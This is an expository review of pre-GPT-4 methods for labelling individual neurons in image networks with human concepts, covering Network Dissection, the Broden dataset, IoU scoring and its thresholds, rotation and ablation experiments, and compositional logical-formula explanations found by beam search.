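# Labelling neurons with human concepts before GPT-4: Network Dissection and compositional explanations

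## How can a neuron be given a label, and how is the label scored?

An artificial neural network computes its output through layers of small numerical components called neurons or units. Engineers decide how many units there are and how they connect, but training sets the numbers that govern each unit, and nobody assigns it a role. Neuron labelling is the attempt to identify what a single unit responds to after training and describe it in ordinary words such as "airplane" or "red". In 2023 OpenAI used its language model GPT-4 to write such descriptions for the neurons of an older model, GPT-2. In most earlier work, researchers instead compared each unit's behaviour with images or sentences that people had already annotated. Much of that work builds on *Network Dissection* (2017), by Bau, Zhou and colleagues, which presented a method for networks that process images.

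### Units and their activation maps

Those networks were convolutional. A convolutional layer has a set of filters, each a small grid of learned weights. The layer slides each filter across its input and computes one number, called an *activation*, at each position. A filter together with its activations is a *unit*, and the grid of activations for one image is the unit's *activation map*. A high value in the top left of the map means that something in the top left of the image matches the filter. In AlexNet, a 2012 network that appears in much of this research, the fifth convolutional layer has 256 units, each of which produces a 13 by 13 map for every image.

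The map shows where in an image a unit responds but doesn't name what it responds to. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) got names by asking people. They showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, the 60 images that activated a unit most strongly, with the region that caused the response highlighted. Workers described the common theme in their own words and marked the images that did not fit it. The researchers also planted three images that did not belong, to check that workers were being careful. In each layer, about 60% of units had a theme that fitted more than 75% of their images.

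This takes human time for every unit, and *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), which extends the Network Dissection method, notes that it does not scale to networks as large as ResNet, a much deeper design than AlexNet. A unit's top images also show only what is present when the unit responds strongly, not whether other images contain the same thing without activating it. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If a unit responds only to the dogs and the cat, "pet" describes it exactly, but "animal" fits the top images equally well because they all show animals. Ruling out "animal" requires looking at pictures that don't activate the unit, such as the bear.

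### Broden, the annotated images

Network Dissection therefore starts from images in which the locations of many things are already known. In this literature, a *concept* is a human label with annotations that show where the labelled thing appears. A *probing dataset* is a collection of annotated inputs that researchers use only to analyse units. It can differ from the network's training data, as La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) point out in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*.

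Bau and colleagues assembled a probing dataset, Broden (the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset), from five collections: ADE, Pascal-Context, Pascal-Part, OpenSurfaces and the Describable Textures Dataset. Its concepts fall into six categories.

| Category | Concepts | Source | Average images per concept | What a label covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | ADE | 38 | whole image |
| Object | 584 | ADE, Pascal-Context | 491 | individual pixels |
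| Part | 234 | ADE, Pascal-Part | 854 | individual pixels |
| Material | 32 | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 | individual pixels |
| Texture | 47 | Describable Textures | 140 | whole image |
| Colour | 11 | computed automatically | 59,250 | individual pixels |

The stated total is 1,197 concepts, but the category counts add up to 1,376. The papers don't explain the difference, which may come from words that occur in more than one category. To merge the collections, the researchers combined synonyms, dropped distinctions such as "left" and "top", excluded 29 overly general words (such as "machine" for a car) and kept only labels with at least ten images. One pixel can carry several labels. A pixel on the left front leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black", so a unit that responds there might match any of the three, and telling which requires checking its responses across the rest of the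 dataset.

### From activations to a score

Network Dissection treats each unit as if it were a crude program for outlining one concept, then scores the outlines. Without any further training, it runs every Broden image through the network and records the activation maps.

Activations are graded numbers, whereas an annotation is simply present or absent at a pixel. To compare them, one has to turn the activations into yes-or-no values as well. Units differ in scale, and an activation of 5 may be routine for one unit and exceptional for another, so each unit $k$ gets its own threshold $T_k$. Bau and colleagues set it at the level that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting every position in every image:

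$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

On a 13 by 13 map, that averages less than one position per image. A unit that responds to airplanes would be on across patches of a few images and off nearly everywhere else.

The map is also far coarser than the annotations, so the method first enlarges it to their resolution by bilinear interpolation, which fills in each new pixel with a weighted average of the nearest original values. Every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold $T_k$ then counts as "on".

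The choice of 0.5% affects the labels. Zhou and colleagues varied the threshold from 0.25% to 4%. With looser thresholds, more units were labelled with colours and textures. In one case, a unit sensitive to paintings and a unit sensitive to horses both matched "brown" best. With a threshold tighter than 0.5%, the method missed some objects. They chose 0.5% to identify the specific things a unit responds to, but the label then describes only the extreme top of the unit's range. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023), La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco object that this gives a partial view, and they also found that moving the threshold changes the explanations. La Rosa and Gilpin, however, still describe 0.5% as the common setting.

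The score itself is *intersection over union*, or IoU. Write $M_k(x)$ for the pixels of image $x$ where unit $k$ is on, and $L_c(x)$ for the pixels that carry concept $c$. Then

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The numerator counts pixels where the unit is on and the concept is present, and the denominator counts pixels where at least one of these is true. A score of 0 means no overlap and 1 means a perfect match. Both counts cover the whole dataset, so each pair of unit and concept gets a single ratio rather than an average of image scores. The counts exclude images with no label from the concept's category. Otherwise, a unit that responded to an unlabelled car in a texture photograph would score lower because the annotation was missing.

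IoU deals with the pet problem because it falls when a label is too broad or too narrow. In the six-picture example, "pet" scores 1, "dog" 0.67, "animal" 0.5 and "cat" 0.33. Oikarinen and colleagues used the same idea to test 18 scoring measures. They deleted half of a correct concept's labels at random, or added random false labels until the concept had doubled in size, and checked whether the score dropped. IoU and plain correlation were among the five measures that passed both tests. They also graded how reliably each measure ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, using neurons whose true concept was known. On a scale where 1 is perfect, IoU scored 0.81 and correlation 0.88. They suspect IoU scored lower because of its on/off step, which discards information and relies on one cut-off suiting every neuron.

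The method then computes the IoU of the unit with every concept in Broden and labels the unit with the highest-scoring concept. If that score exceeds 0.04, the unit counts as a *detector* of the concept. A unit may exceed 0.04 for several concepts, but only the highest-scoring one is counted. To summarise a layer, Bau and colleagues count the different concepts that its detectors cover and call this number *unique detectors*.

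### Is 0.04 a low bar?

The IoU cut-off for labelling a unit certainly looks low. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, calls it "surprisingly low", notes that it comes without explanation, and adds that even the best units shown in the 2017 paper reach an IoU of only about 0.30. Bau and colleagues reported that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but leave the ranking of networks stable. This is a reason not to worry about comparisons between networks, but it doesn't show that any individual label is right.

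An invented example, not from the papers, illustrates the scale. A dataset has 1,000,000 positions. The unit is on at 5,000 of them (0.5%), and the concept covers 50,000 (5%).

- **Best case.** All 5,000 "on" positions lie inside the concept. The intersection is 5,000, the union is 50,000, and the IoU is 0.10. No unit with this threshold can do better on this concept.
- **Chance.** The "on" positions fall without regard to the concept, so 5% of them, 250, land inside it. The union is 54,750 and the IoU is about 0.005.
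- **At the cut-off.** An IoU of 0.04 requires about 2,115 "on" positions inside the concept. That is 42% of them, more than eight times the chance rate.

So 0.04 is low in absolute terms and still far above chance. The ceiling in general is the smaller of the two shares divided by the larger. It follows that a concept covering more than 12.5% of positions could never have a detector, however faithfully a unit tracked it, and neither could one covering less than 0.02%. (The real shares vary somewhat, since the enlargement and the restriction to labelled images both shift them.)

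The ceiling resolves the complaint that 0.04 is far from 1, but not all of Freiesleben's worry, because in this example 58% of the positions where the unit responds most strongly are outside the concept used as its label. That share can be even larger for smaller concepts. If the concept covers just 0.5% of positions, the same share as the unit, an IoU of 0.04 requires only 8% of the unit's "on" positions to fall inside the concept. That is still about fifteen times chance, but "airplane" would be an odd summary of a unit whose strongest responses are outside airplanes 92% of the time. A score just above the cut-off is evidence that the unit and concept are associated, but not of much more.

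A unit with a middling score can still be fairly useful. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examined a network trained to classify scenes, this time counting the top 1% of activations as on. Unit 150 had an IoU of only 0.09 with "airplane", but in a separate set of photographs its peak activation distinguished airplane classes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. IoU measures how well the unit traces an airplane's outline, which is harder than detecting that an airplane is present.

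### What a fixed list of concepts leaves out

A unit can only receive a label that is in the dataset. Bau and colleagues note that a unit scores as uninterpretable if it matches a concept that people understand but Broden lacks. Zhou and colleagues give "the corner of a room" as an example. They also mention units that are more specific than the vocabulary. A unit that responds only to the legs of wooden stools would overlap with a small fraction of all chair pixels and might fail the cut-off for "chair". A low score can therefore mean either that the unit follows no human concept or that nobody annotated the one it follows, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

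Later researchers loosened the restriction. The 2020 study by Bau and colleagues replaced hand-drawn annotations with the output of a segmentation model, a network that outlines objects, which let it cover 1,825 concepts. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) went further by using models that can outline whatever a typed word names, though a person still has to think of the word.

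A neuron's label depends on the choice of images as well as the choice of words. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) labelled 123 neurons of one network twice, once with the ADE images in Broden and once with the Pascal images. Sixty of the neurons got very different labels. Neuron 239 was "pool table" on ADE, with an IoU of 0.069, and "horse" on Pascal, with 0.171, both above the cut-off. A concept from one dataset usually scored below 0.04 on the other, which suggests that these neurons don't simply respond to both concepts. On this evidence, a label applies to a neuron as probed with a particular dataset, and it would be a mistake to quote the label without naming that dataset.

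Some units do respond to several unrelated things, and these are called *polysemantic*. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe one in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They checked that it was not responding to some subtle feature that cats and cars share. Network Dissection handles such a unit badly, because it allows only one concept per unit and every response to anything else lowers the score. In the invented case above, suppose the unit's 5,000 "on" positions divide equally among three concepts, each covering 5% of the dataset. The IoU with each is then 0.031, which is below the cut-off, so the unit does not count as a detector of any of them, even though the three concepts together cover everything it responds to. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) accommodates such units by allowing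 the label to be a logical formula.

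## How many neurons matched a human concept, and did the match mean anything?

Papers on Network Dissection report three figures that are easy to confuse: how many units people find interpretable, how often people accept the method's labels for those units, and the number of unique detectors, which counts different concepts rather than units. The networks studied date from 2012 to 2017 and are small by today's standards.

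### What human raters accepted

Bau and colleagues checked their labels on a version of AlexNet trained on Places205, which has 2.4 million photographs in 205 scene categories such as "kitchen" and "coast". To start, three raters looked at the image patches that activated a unit most strongly, and each wrote a short phrase describing them and gave a confidence score. The researchers kept the most common phrase, or the most confident one when the raters disagreed. If raters then judged that phrase valid, the unit counted as interpretable.

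In Zhou and colleagues' study, raters saw 15 images with highlighted patches for each interpretable unit and voted on whether a phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases came from people and some from Network Dissection, and raters didn't know which were which.

| AlexNet layer | Interpretable units | Automatic labels accepted | Human labels accepted | Share of all units with an accepted automatic label |
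|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 37% | 82% | 22% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 56% | 76% | 28% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 54% | 83% | 35% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 59% | 82% | 40% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 71% | 91% | 54% |

The last column is this report's own estimate, the product of the first two percentages. It assumes that no label would suit a unit that people couldn't interpret. People could interpret three quarters of the units in the fifth layer, but by this estimate the method found an acceptable label for only about half of them all.

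The automatic labels were worst for textures. In the fifth layer, raters accepted 39% of the automatic labels on texture units and 96% of the human ones. On object units, they accepted 75% of the automatic labels and 90% of the human ones. On scene units, they accepted slightly more of the automatic labels (86%) than the human ones (81%). Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result in the first layer to Broden, which has too few colours and textures to describe what the units there respond to.

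Raters in this evaluation saw only patches that activated the unit, so they could reject a label that didn't fit those patches but not one that was too broad. The "pet" and "animal" example has the same weakness.

The number of interpretable units also depends heavily on what people are asked. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, studied the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 object categories. They showed people synthetic images, optimised to activate a unit, and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. Colours and textures didn't count. At least 80% of people said yes for only 4.3% of the units. This doesn't refute the 76% reported by Bau and colleagues, because the two studies used different training data, images and definitions of success,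 and both figures depend on those choices as well as on AlexNet.

### Unique detectors are not matched units

In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues examined a VGG-16 network (a 2014 design) trained on 365 scene categories. The 512 units of its last convolutional layer matched 93 concepts with an IoU of at least 0.04: 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Each unit gets only one label, so at least 93 units (18%) had a match. The true number is higher because many concepts matched several units. The paper charts the number of units for each concept, but its text gives no total.

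An appendix by Gale and colleagues shows how far the number of detectors can exceed the number of unique detectors. It lists the units that Network Dissection labelled "bus" in a late layer of three networks: 7 in VGG-16 trained on scenes, 17 in GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) trained on scenes, and 25 in GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet. Those 25 units count as one unique detector.

### What changed the counts

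The kinds of concepts that neurons matched changed clearly with depth. In AlexNet, colours and textures dominated the first two layers, while objects and parts became more common in the last two. In VGG-16, the last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes and the layer two steps earlier matched 28, although the earlier layer matched slightly more parts.

Zhou and colleagues ranked five network designs by the number of unique detectors in the last convolutional layer. ResNet came first, then DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Layer size probably explains part of this ranking, since VGG came first when they divided by the number of units in the layer. Widening AlexNet's fifth layer from 256 to 768 units produced many more unique detectors with almost no change in accuracy, but widening it further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts.

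Bau and colleagues found that networks with more unique object detectors tended to do better when reused for the new task of recognising human actions. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, point out that this compares absolute counts across networks of different sizes and depths. If a fixed fraction of units match concepts, a bigger network will have more detectors whether or not those detectors improve its performance.

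The number of unique detectors also depended on the training data. Networks trained on scenes had more than networks trained on ImageNet, perhaps because a scene contains several objects and recognising those objects helps to identify the scene. Self-supervised networks, which learn from tasks that need no human labels, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. One such network, trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs, had almost no colour detectors. It never received colour as an input, so this result is expected if units come to represent whatever the task requires.

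Labels can also change with further training. Zhou and colleagues continued training an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on scenes. Of the 256 units in the fifth layer, 139 kept their concept. One of the others went from matching white dogs to matching waterfalls. When a unit's concept changed, the old and new concepts often looked alike in colour, texture or shape.

### The rotation experiment

A unit's match with a concept would be much less interesting if almost any mixture of units matched a concept equally well. At each image position, AlexNet's fifth layer computes 256 activations, which define a point in a 256-dimensional space. Each unit is an axis of that space, and a weighted mixture of units is some other direction.

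Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that individual high-level units were no more interpretable than random mixtures of units. Bau and colleagues took this as their default hypothesis, under which interpretable directions are common, so some units will lie along them whatever the axes are. Their alternative hypothesis was that interpretable directions are unusual and training tends to line them up with individual units.

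To decide between the two hypotheses, they drew a random orthogonal matrix $Q$, which rotates the space without stretching it. If $f(x)$ is the layer's output for image $x$, then $Qf(x)$ is a set of 256 new "units", each a random mixture of the old ones. They then ran Network Dissection on the rotated layer. Under the default hypothesis, the rotated units should match different concepts, but about as many of them. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%, and partial rotations caused smaller falls. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on Places365 and on ImageNet, and the number of unique detectors dropped in both.

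The rotation loses no information, because multiplying by the transpose $Q^T$ undoes it. Let $g$ be the rest of the network, and define $g'(r) = g(Q^T r)$. Then

$$g'(Qf(x)) = g(Q^T Q f(x)) = g(f(x))$$

so the rotated network gives the same answer as the original for every image. One might object that $g'$ succeeds only because it has the reverse rotation built in, and that a network would struggle to learn from rotated activations. Zhou and colleagues tested this by freezing AlexNet's convolutional layers and retraining its top layers from scratch. Accuracy had been 50.3%. It rose to 51.9% with the original activations and to 51.7% with the rotated ones. A network can therefore lose most of its concept matches and classify about as well as before.

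The experiment is good evidence that units align with Broden's concepts better than random directions do, but not that units are the best directions available. In 256 dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt{256} \approx 0.06$, where 1 would mean parallel. If a concept's direction lay between the axes, a random rotation would almost certainly miss it. Finding it would take a deliberate search, like the one OpenAI later ran in GPT-2.

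Something like a rotation may also happen during ordinary training. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's activations during training. Adding it to AlexNet significantly reduced the number of detectors, though accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easy for the network to rotate its axes. This can't fully explain the counts, since ResNet uses batch normalisation and still had the most unique detectors.

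### Is a matched unit a good detector?

Unit 150 of VGG-16, the airplane unit with an IoU of 0.09, is the best-known evidence that a match meant something. The network's training labels included "airfield", "hangar" and "runway" but no "airplane", and photographs in those categories don't always contain one. Bau and colleagues tested the unit on ImageNet photographs, which the network had not seen. A single cut-off on the unit's peak activation separated "airliner" and "warplane" from the other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy.

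Gale and colleagues object to calling such units detectors. They tested the "bus" units on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which showed buses. On average, every unit responded more strongly to buses. But when they looked at the 100 photographs that activated each unit most, 58 showed buses for the best unit, and none or almost none did for many others. A higher IoU didn't guarantee more buses in the top 100. In GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the unit with the highest IoU for "bus" (0.11) had none, while the unit with 58 had an IoU of 0.08.

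The two findings look contradictory mainly because they are about different quantities. Balanced accuracy gives airplanes and non-airplanes equal weight, however rare airplanes are. Suppose unit 150 is right 85.6% of the time on each group, and 200 photographs in 100,000 show airplanes. The unit's activation would exceed the cut-off on about 171 of the airplane photographs, but also on 14.4% of the other 99,800, or roughly 14,400. Only about 1 in 85 of the photographs above the cut-off would show an airplane. A stricter cut-off would give fewer false alarms but miss more airplanes.

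Gale and colleagues concede that whether this counts as a detector is partly a matter of terminology. I still would not read "airplane detector" as meaning that a strong response implies an airplane. Buses made up 0.3% of the photographs and 58 of the best bus unit's top 100, which is nearly 200 times the rate expected by chance, but the other 42 showed something else.

### What happens when researchers remove units?

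A unit might track a concept without the network using it. Researchers test this by *ablation*, which means forcing a unit's output to zero and measuring how much worse the network performs.

Morcos and colleagues compared the damage with each unit's *class selectivity*:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Here $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-max}$ is its average over all other classes. A score of 1 means the unit responds to a single class, and 0 means it responds equally to all. Removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing others. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, more selective units were less important (correlation −0.43), mostly because of the early layers. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective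 units may mislead researchers about how networks work.

However, they measured selectivity for the network's output classes, not for concepts such as those in Broden, and they say their results may not generalize. A unit that matches "snow" could respond to several kinds of scene and so have low class selectivity.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that removing a unit can greatly reduce accuracy on particular classes while barely changing overall accuracy. They removed a unit that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 scene categories. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on "youth hostel" and by 15 on "bedroom". A 23-point loss in one of 365 equally sized classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points. For more than half of the units in the fifth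 layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

With 365 classes, the worst-affected one will show some drop in accuracy by chance. The comparison with random directions is therefore more convincing, because removing those lowered accuracy less on the worst-affected class than removing units did. Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's IoU with each concept, which class would lose the most accuracy when the unit was removed. It was right for 38.7% of units in networks it had not been trained on. This connects the concept scores to the effect of removing units, which class selectivity alone could not do.

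In a 2020 study, Bau and colleagues removed groups of units from VGG-16. They measured how accurately the network distinguished each class from all others, a test on which guessing scores 50%. The four units whose individual removal most reduced accuracy on "ski resort" matched snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units removed | "Ski resort" accuracy | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
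| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for "ski resort" | 64.0% | not stated |
| The 20 most important for "ski resort" | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Across the 365 classes, removing the 20 most important units for a class left accuracy on that class at 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. The researchers ranked the units on training images and measured the drop in accuracy on separate ones, so the result isn't an artefact of picking units that happened to matter on the test set. Units important to many classes also tended to have higher IoU scores.

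These removals show that each class depends on a small group of units. They are weaker evidence about the labels, because the researchers chose the units by their effect and looked at the labels afterwards. In another experiment from the same study, Bau and colleagues started with the labels. They took a network that generates pictures of churches, ranked the units of one layer by their IoU with "tree", and switched off the top 20. The area covered by trees fell by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures, while buildings and other objects stayed largely the same. Turning on 20 "door" units added doors to buildings, though almost never to trees or the sky. The labels correctly indicated what would change, which I find the strongest evidence in this literature that a match can mean something.

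These results don't show that networks need such units. Ablation damages a network that learned to work with the unit in place, so it gives little evidence about whether another solution was possible. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added a penalty for class selectivity to the training objective. In one ResNet they cut average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and in another, accuracy improved by over 2%. They also found that selectivity had generally declined in mixtures of units, rather than merely moving there. Their measure is again about classes rather than concepts, but the finding fits with the rotation result in suggesting that units that match something recognisable are only one way for a network to do its job.

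### Tests on newer vision models

A convolutional unit in an early layer takes input from only a small patch of the image, so it could hardly respond to a whole object. By 2025, many vision systems were transformers, which can combine information from the whole image in their first layer, so they might have represented objects that early.

*From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) labelled neurons in four vision transformers, including CLIP and DINOv2, each with 12 layers of 768 neurons. Instead of Network Dissection, it used CLIP-Dissect, which needs no annotated images. This method uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to judge how well each of 20,000 common words fits each image, then gives a neuron the word that best fits the images that activate it. Early layers mostly had colour labels, middle layers had many textures, and late layers had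 objects, animals and plants. The number of different concepts roughly doubled from the early layers to the late ones. In the first layer of one model, 19 neurons had the label "green".

This supports the older finding about depth, but it doesn't give a new estimate of the share of units that match a concept. Dorszewski and colleagues kept only neurons that scored above their layer's average, so the cutoff largely determined how many remained, roughly 310 to 330 of 768 in each layer. They cite an earlier user study of CLIP-Dissect, in which about 55 to 80% of descriptions fitted and 20 to 30% of neurons had no simple description.

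Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether labels stay the same when the sample of images changes. They drew 100 random resamples of the probing dataset and relabelled neurons in a ResNet-50 each time. Network Dissection's labels were more stable and more concrete than CLIP-Dissect's, which included abstract words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection benefits from using information about where in the image a concept appears. All the resamples came from the same dataset, so a label could pass this test and still change with a different one, as "pool table" did when it became "horse".

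## What changed when a label could be a logical formula?

Mu and Andreas kept Network Dissection's threshold and score but allowed labels that combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. For example, the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" covers every pixel that belongs to water or a river and isn't blue. They call such a label a *compositional explanation*.

### How the search builds a formula

Mu and Andreas studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to classify scenes. They used the ADE images from Broden, which are labelled with 1,105 concepts. Scoring a formula takes no new annotation because the existing labels already mark the pixels for each concept. OR combines the pixels of two concepts, AND keeps only the pixels they share, and NOT takes every pixel outside a concept. The IoU calculation then works as before.

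The difficulty is the number of formulas. With 1,105 concepts and three ways to attach each new one (AND, OR and AND NOT), there are about 12 billion formulas of just three different concepts, counting different orders separately. Mu and Andreas therefore used *beam search*, which follows a few good candidates and drops the rest:

1. Score every single concept against the unit and keep the 10 best. The top one is the label that Network Dissection would give.
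2. Extend each of the 10 by one concept, trying every concept with every operator. This gives roughly 33,000 new formulas to score.
3. Keep the 10 best of those, and repeat up to a maximum length.

For unit 106, for example, the best single concept is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, which is enough for Network Dissection to call the unit a bullring detector. With three concepts, the label becomes "bullring OR pitch OR volleyball court" and the IoU rises to 0.12. The ten-concept formula adds the batter's box, baseball stadiums, baseball fields, tennis courts and badminton courts, excludes football fields and railings, and reaches 0.17. The unit responds to sports fields in general, and "bullring" was the closest single concept.

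### What the formulas found in a scene network

The mean IoU across all 512 units rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Longer formulas added little. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen units by hand, along with their ten-concept formulas. They judged that 88 (69%) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that the other 40 (31%) were polysemantic.

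| Judgement | Units | Example from the same network |
|---|---|---|
| Things that look alike, with related names | 50 | vineyard OR orchard OR corn field |
| Things that look alike, with unrelated names | 28 | cradle OR autobus OR fire escape |
| A narrower version of a concept | 10 | (water OR river) AND NOT blue |
| Unrelated things | 40 | bookcase OR fire station OR book |

In the images, the unit responds to vertical rails, the feature shared by cradles, buses and fire escapes. Broden has no label for vertical rails, so the search built the closest formula it could from the labels for objects that have them. The formula is useful evidence, but a person still had to look at the images to work out the explanation.

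With La Rosa and Gilpin's open-vocabulary method, a user can follow up such a guess by adding a new term to the concept list and running the search again. On a ResNet-18, formulas built from machine-drawn outlines scored about as well as those built from human annotations (0.079 against 0.070 for the strongest activations), with each formula scored against its own kind of outline.

The 69% and 31% are also rather uncertain because they depend on human judgement. An inspector who misses the rails would call that unit polysemantic, while another might see a visual similarity between bookcases and fire stations. Even if every judgement is right, sampling only 128 units adds an uncertainty of about 8 percentage points either way.

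Mu and Andreas also found that formulas distinguish units that share a single-concept label. "Pool table" was the best single concept for 15 units, and only 42% of the single-concept labels belonged to just one unit. With three concepts, 97% of the formulas did. They take this as a sign that units specialise, which is partly right, but there are also far more formulas than concepts, so two similar units can easily get different formulas. For example, three units got "sink OR toilet OR bathtub" and two got "sink OR toilet OR countertop", though all five probably do similar jobs.

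### Does a higher IoU mean a better description?

The best formula of up to ten concepts should never score below the best single concept, because a search can always keep the single concept. Some rise in IoU is therefore built in. How easily it rises follows from the definition. Suppose a formula has intersection $I$ and union $U$ with a unit. Joining another concept with OR brings in $\Delta I$ new positions where the unit is on and $\Delta E$ where it is off. The union already contains the first group, because the unit is on there, so the new score is

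$$\frac{I + \Delta I}{U + \Delta E}$$

This exceeds the old IoU, $I / U$, whenever $\Delta I / \Delta E$ does. At an IoU of 0.05, adding a concept raises the score if it brings in more than one matching position for every 20 that don't match. That ratio is about ten times what chance would give for a unit that is on at 0.5% of positions, so the gains aren't just noise. But a search over 1,105 concepts will often find one that qualifies.

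OR can also raise IoU very little. The invented unit from earlier that divides its responses among three concepts had an IoU of 0.031 with each. Joining all three with OR raises this only to 0.033, still below Network Dissection's cut-off, because the formula covers 15% of the dataset and the unit is active on only 0.5% of it.

A rise in IoU also doesn't show whether a combination is meaningful or a jumble. In Mu and Andreas's appendix, unit 16 responds to gyms, windmills and other things, and its IoU rises from 0.031 to 0.112 as the formula grows. Unit 30, which they describe as responding to porches, goes from 0.075 to 0.089. For unit 32, the longer formula is arguably a worse description despite its higher IoU. The best single concept is "red" (0.045), and the three-concept formula is "fire station OR bullring OR boxing ring" (0.058). Mu and Andreas looked at the images and summed up the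 unit as "red things".

Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, compared single concepts with three-concept formulas on detection accuracy, a score that the search had not maximised. It measures how often a unit responds somewhere on the labelled thing in images that contain it. Formulas had the higher IoU for at least 99.8% of units in each of four networks, but the single concept had the higher detection accuracy for 56% of units in ResNet-18, 54% in ResNet-50, 56% in DenseNet-161 and 38% in AlexNet.

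This score is also biased. It measures how reliably the unit responds when the labelled thing is present, so it favours narrow labels. For the pet unit in Oikarinen and colleagues' example, "dog" and "cat" would both get a perfect score, the same as the correct answer. The result shows that the near-total victory on IoU was largely a product of the scoring, but not that half of the units are better labelled with one word.

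La Rosa and colleagues measured how much of a unit's strongest response falls inside the image regions that match its label. The average was only 14% for single concepts and 15% for three-concept formulas, although the formulas had a higher IoU (0.08 against 0.05).

### Did the search find the best formulas?

Beam search can miss the best formula because it never returns to a candidate it has dropped. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025, revised 2026) built a search that is guaranteed to find the best one. For each partial formula, it calculates the highest IoU that any extension could reach. If that maximum is below a score that some other formula is certain to achieve, the search discards the partial formula and all its extensions. On Broden, the search took about 96 minutes per unit, roughly the same as ordinary beam search.

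With three-concept formulas and a beam of five, beam search returned a suboptimal formula for 9% of units in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. The loss in score was small among the ResNet units where beam search and the optimal search disagreed, with a mean IoU of 0.073 for beam search and 0.077 for the best formula. Mu and Andreas used longer formulas and a wider beam, so these percentages don't apply directly to their results.

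A formula with a slightly lower IoU can still have a different meaning. Most of the suboptimal formulas contained different concepts from the best one, and the others joined the same concepts differently. For one unit, the suboptimal formula was "(table OR sink) AND white", with an IoU of 0.036, and the best was "(white AND table) OR sink", with 0.040. The first covers only white tables and white sinks, while the second also covers sinks of other colours. If formulas with different meanings fit a unit almost equally well, the details of the best formula are less reliable than its general meaning.

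Labels containing NOT need particular care. Beam search gave another unit the formula "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". This seems to mean that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but the dataset contains none, so we can't tell whether it does, and the exclusion affects only flowers.

### Below the strongest activations

Like Network Dissection's labels, these formulas describe only the top 0.5% of each unit's activations. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) tested how much of a unit's effect this might leave out. They removed the units of a ResNet-50 one at a time and measured how the network's accuracy and loss (a measure of its error) changed on each image. The 2% of images that activated a unit most accounted for about 10% of its total effect, and the top 10% of images for 31%, so most of the effect came from weaker activations.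 One unit responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so a label based only on its highest activations would miss the animals.

La Rosa and colleagues extended the formulas to the rest of the activation range in a method called *Clustered Compositional Explanations*. It sorts a unit's non-zero activations into five groups, from weakest to strongest, and searches for a separate three-concept formula for each group. Some units showed one theme at every level. Unit 455 of a ResNet-18 responded to streets, in more specific settings as the activation rose. Unit 368 instead responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different levels.

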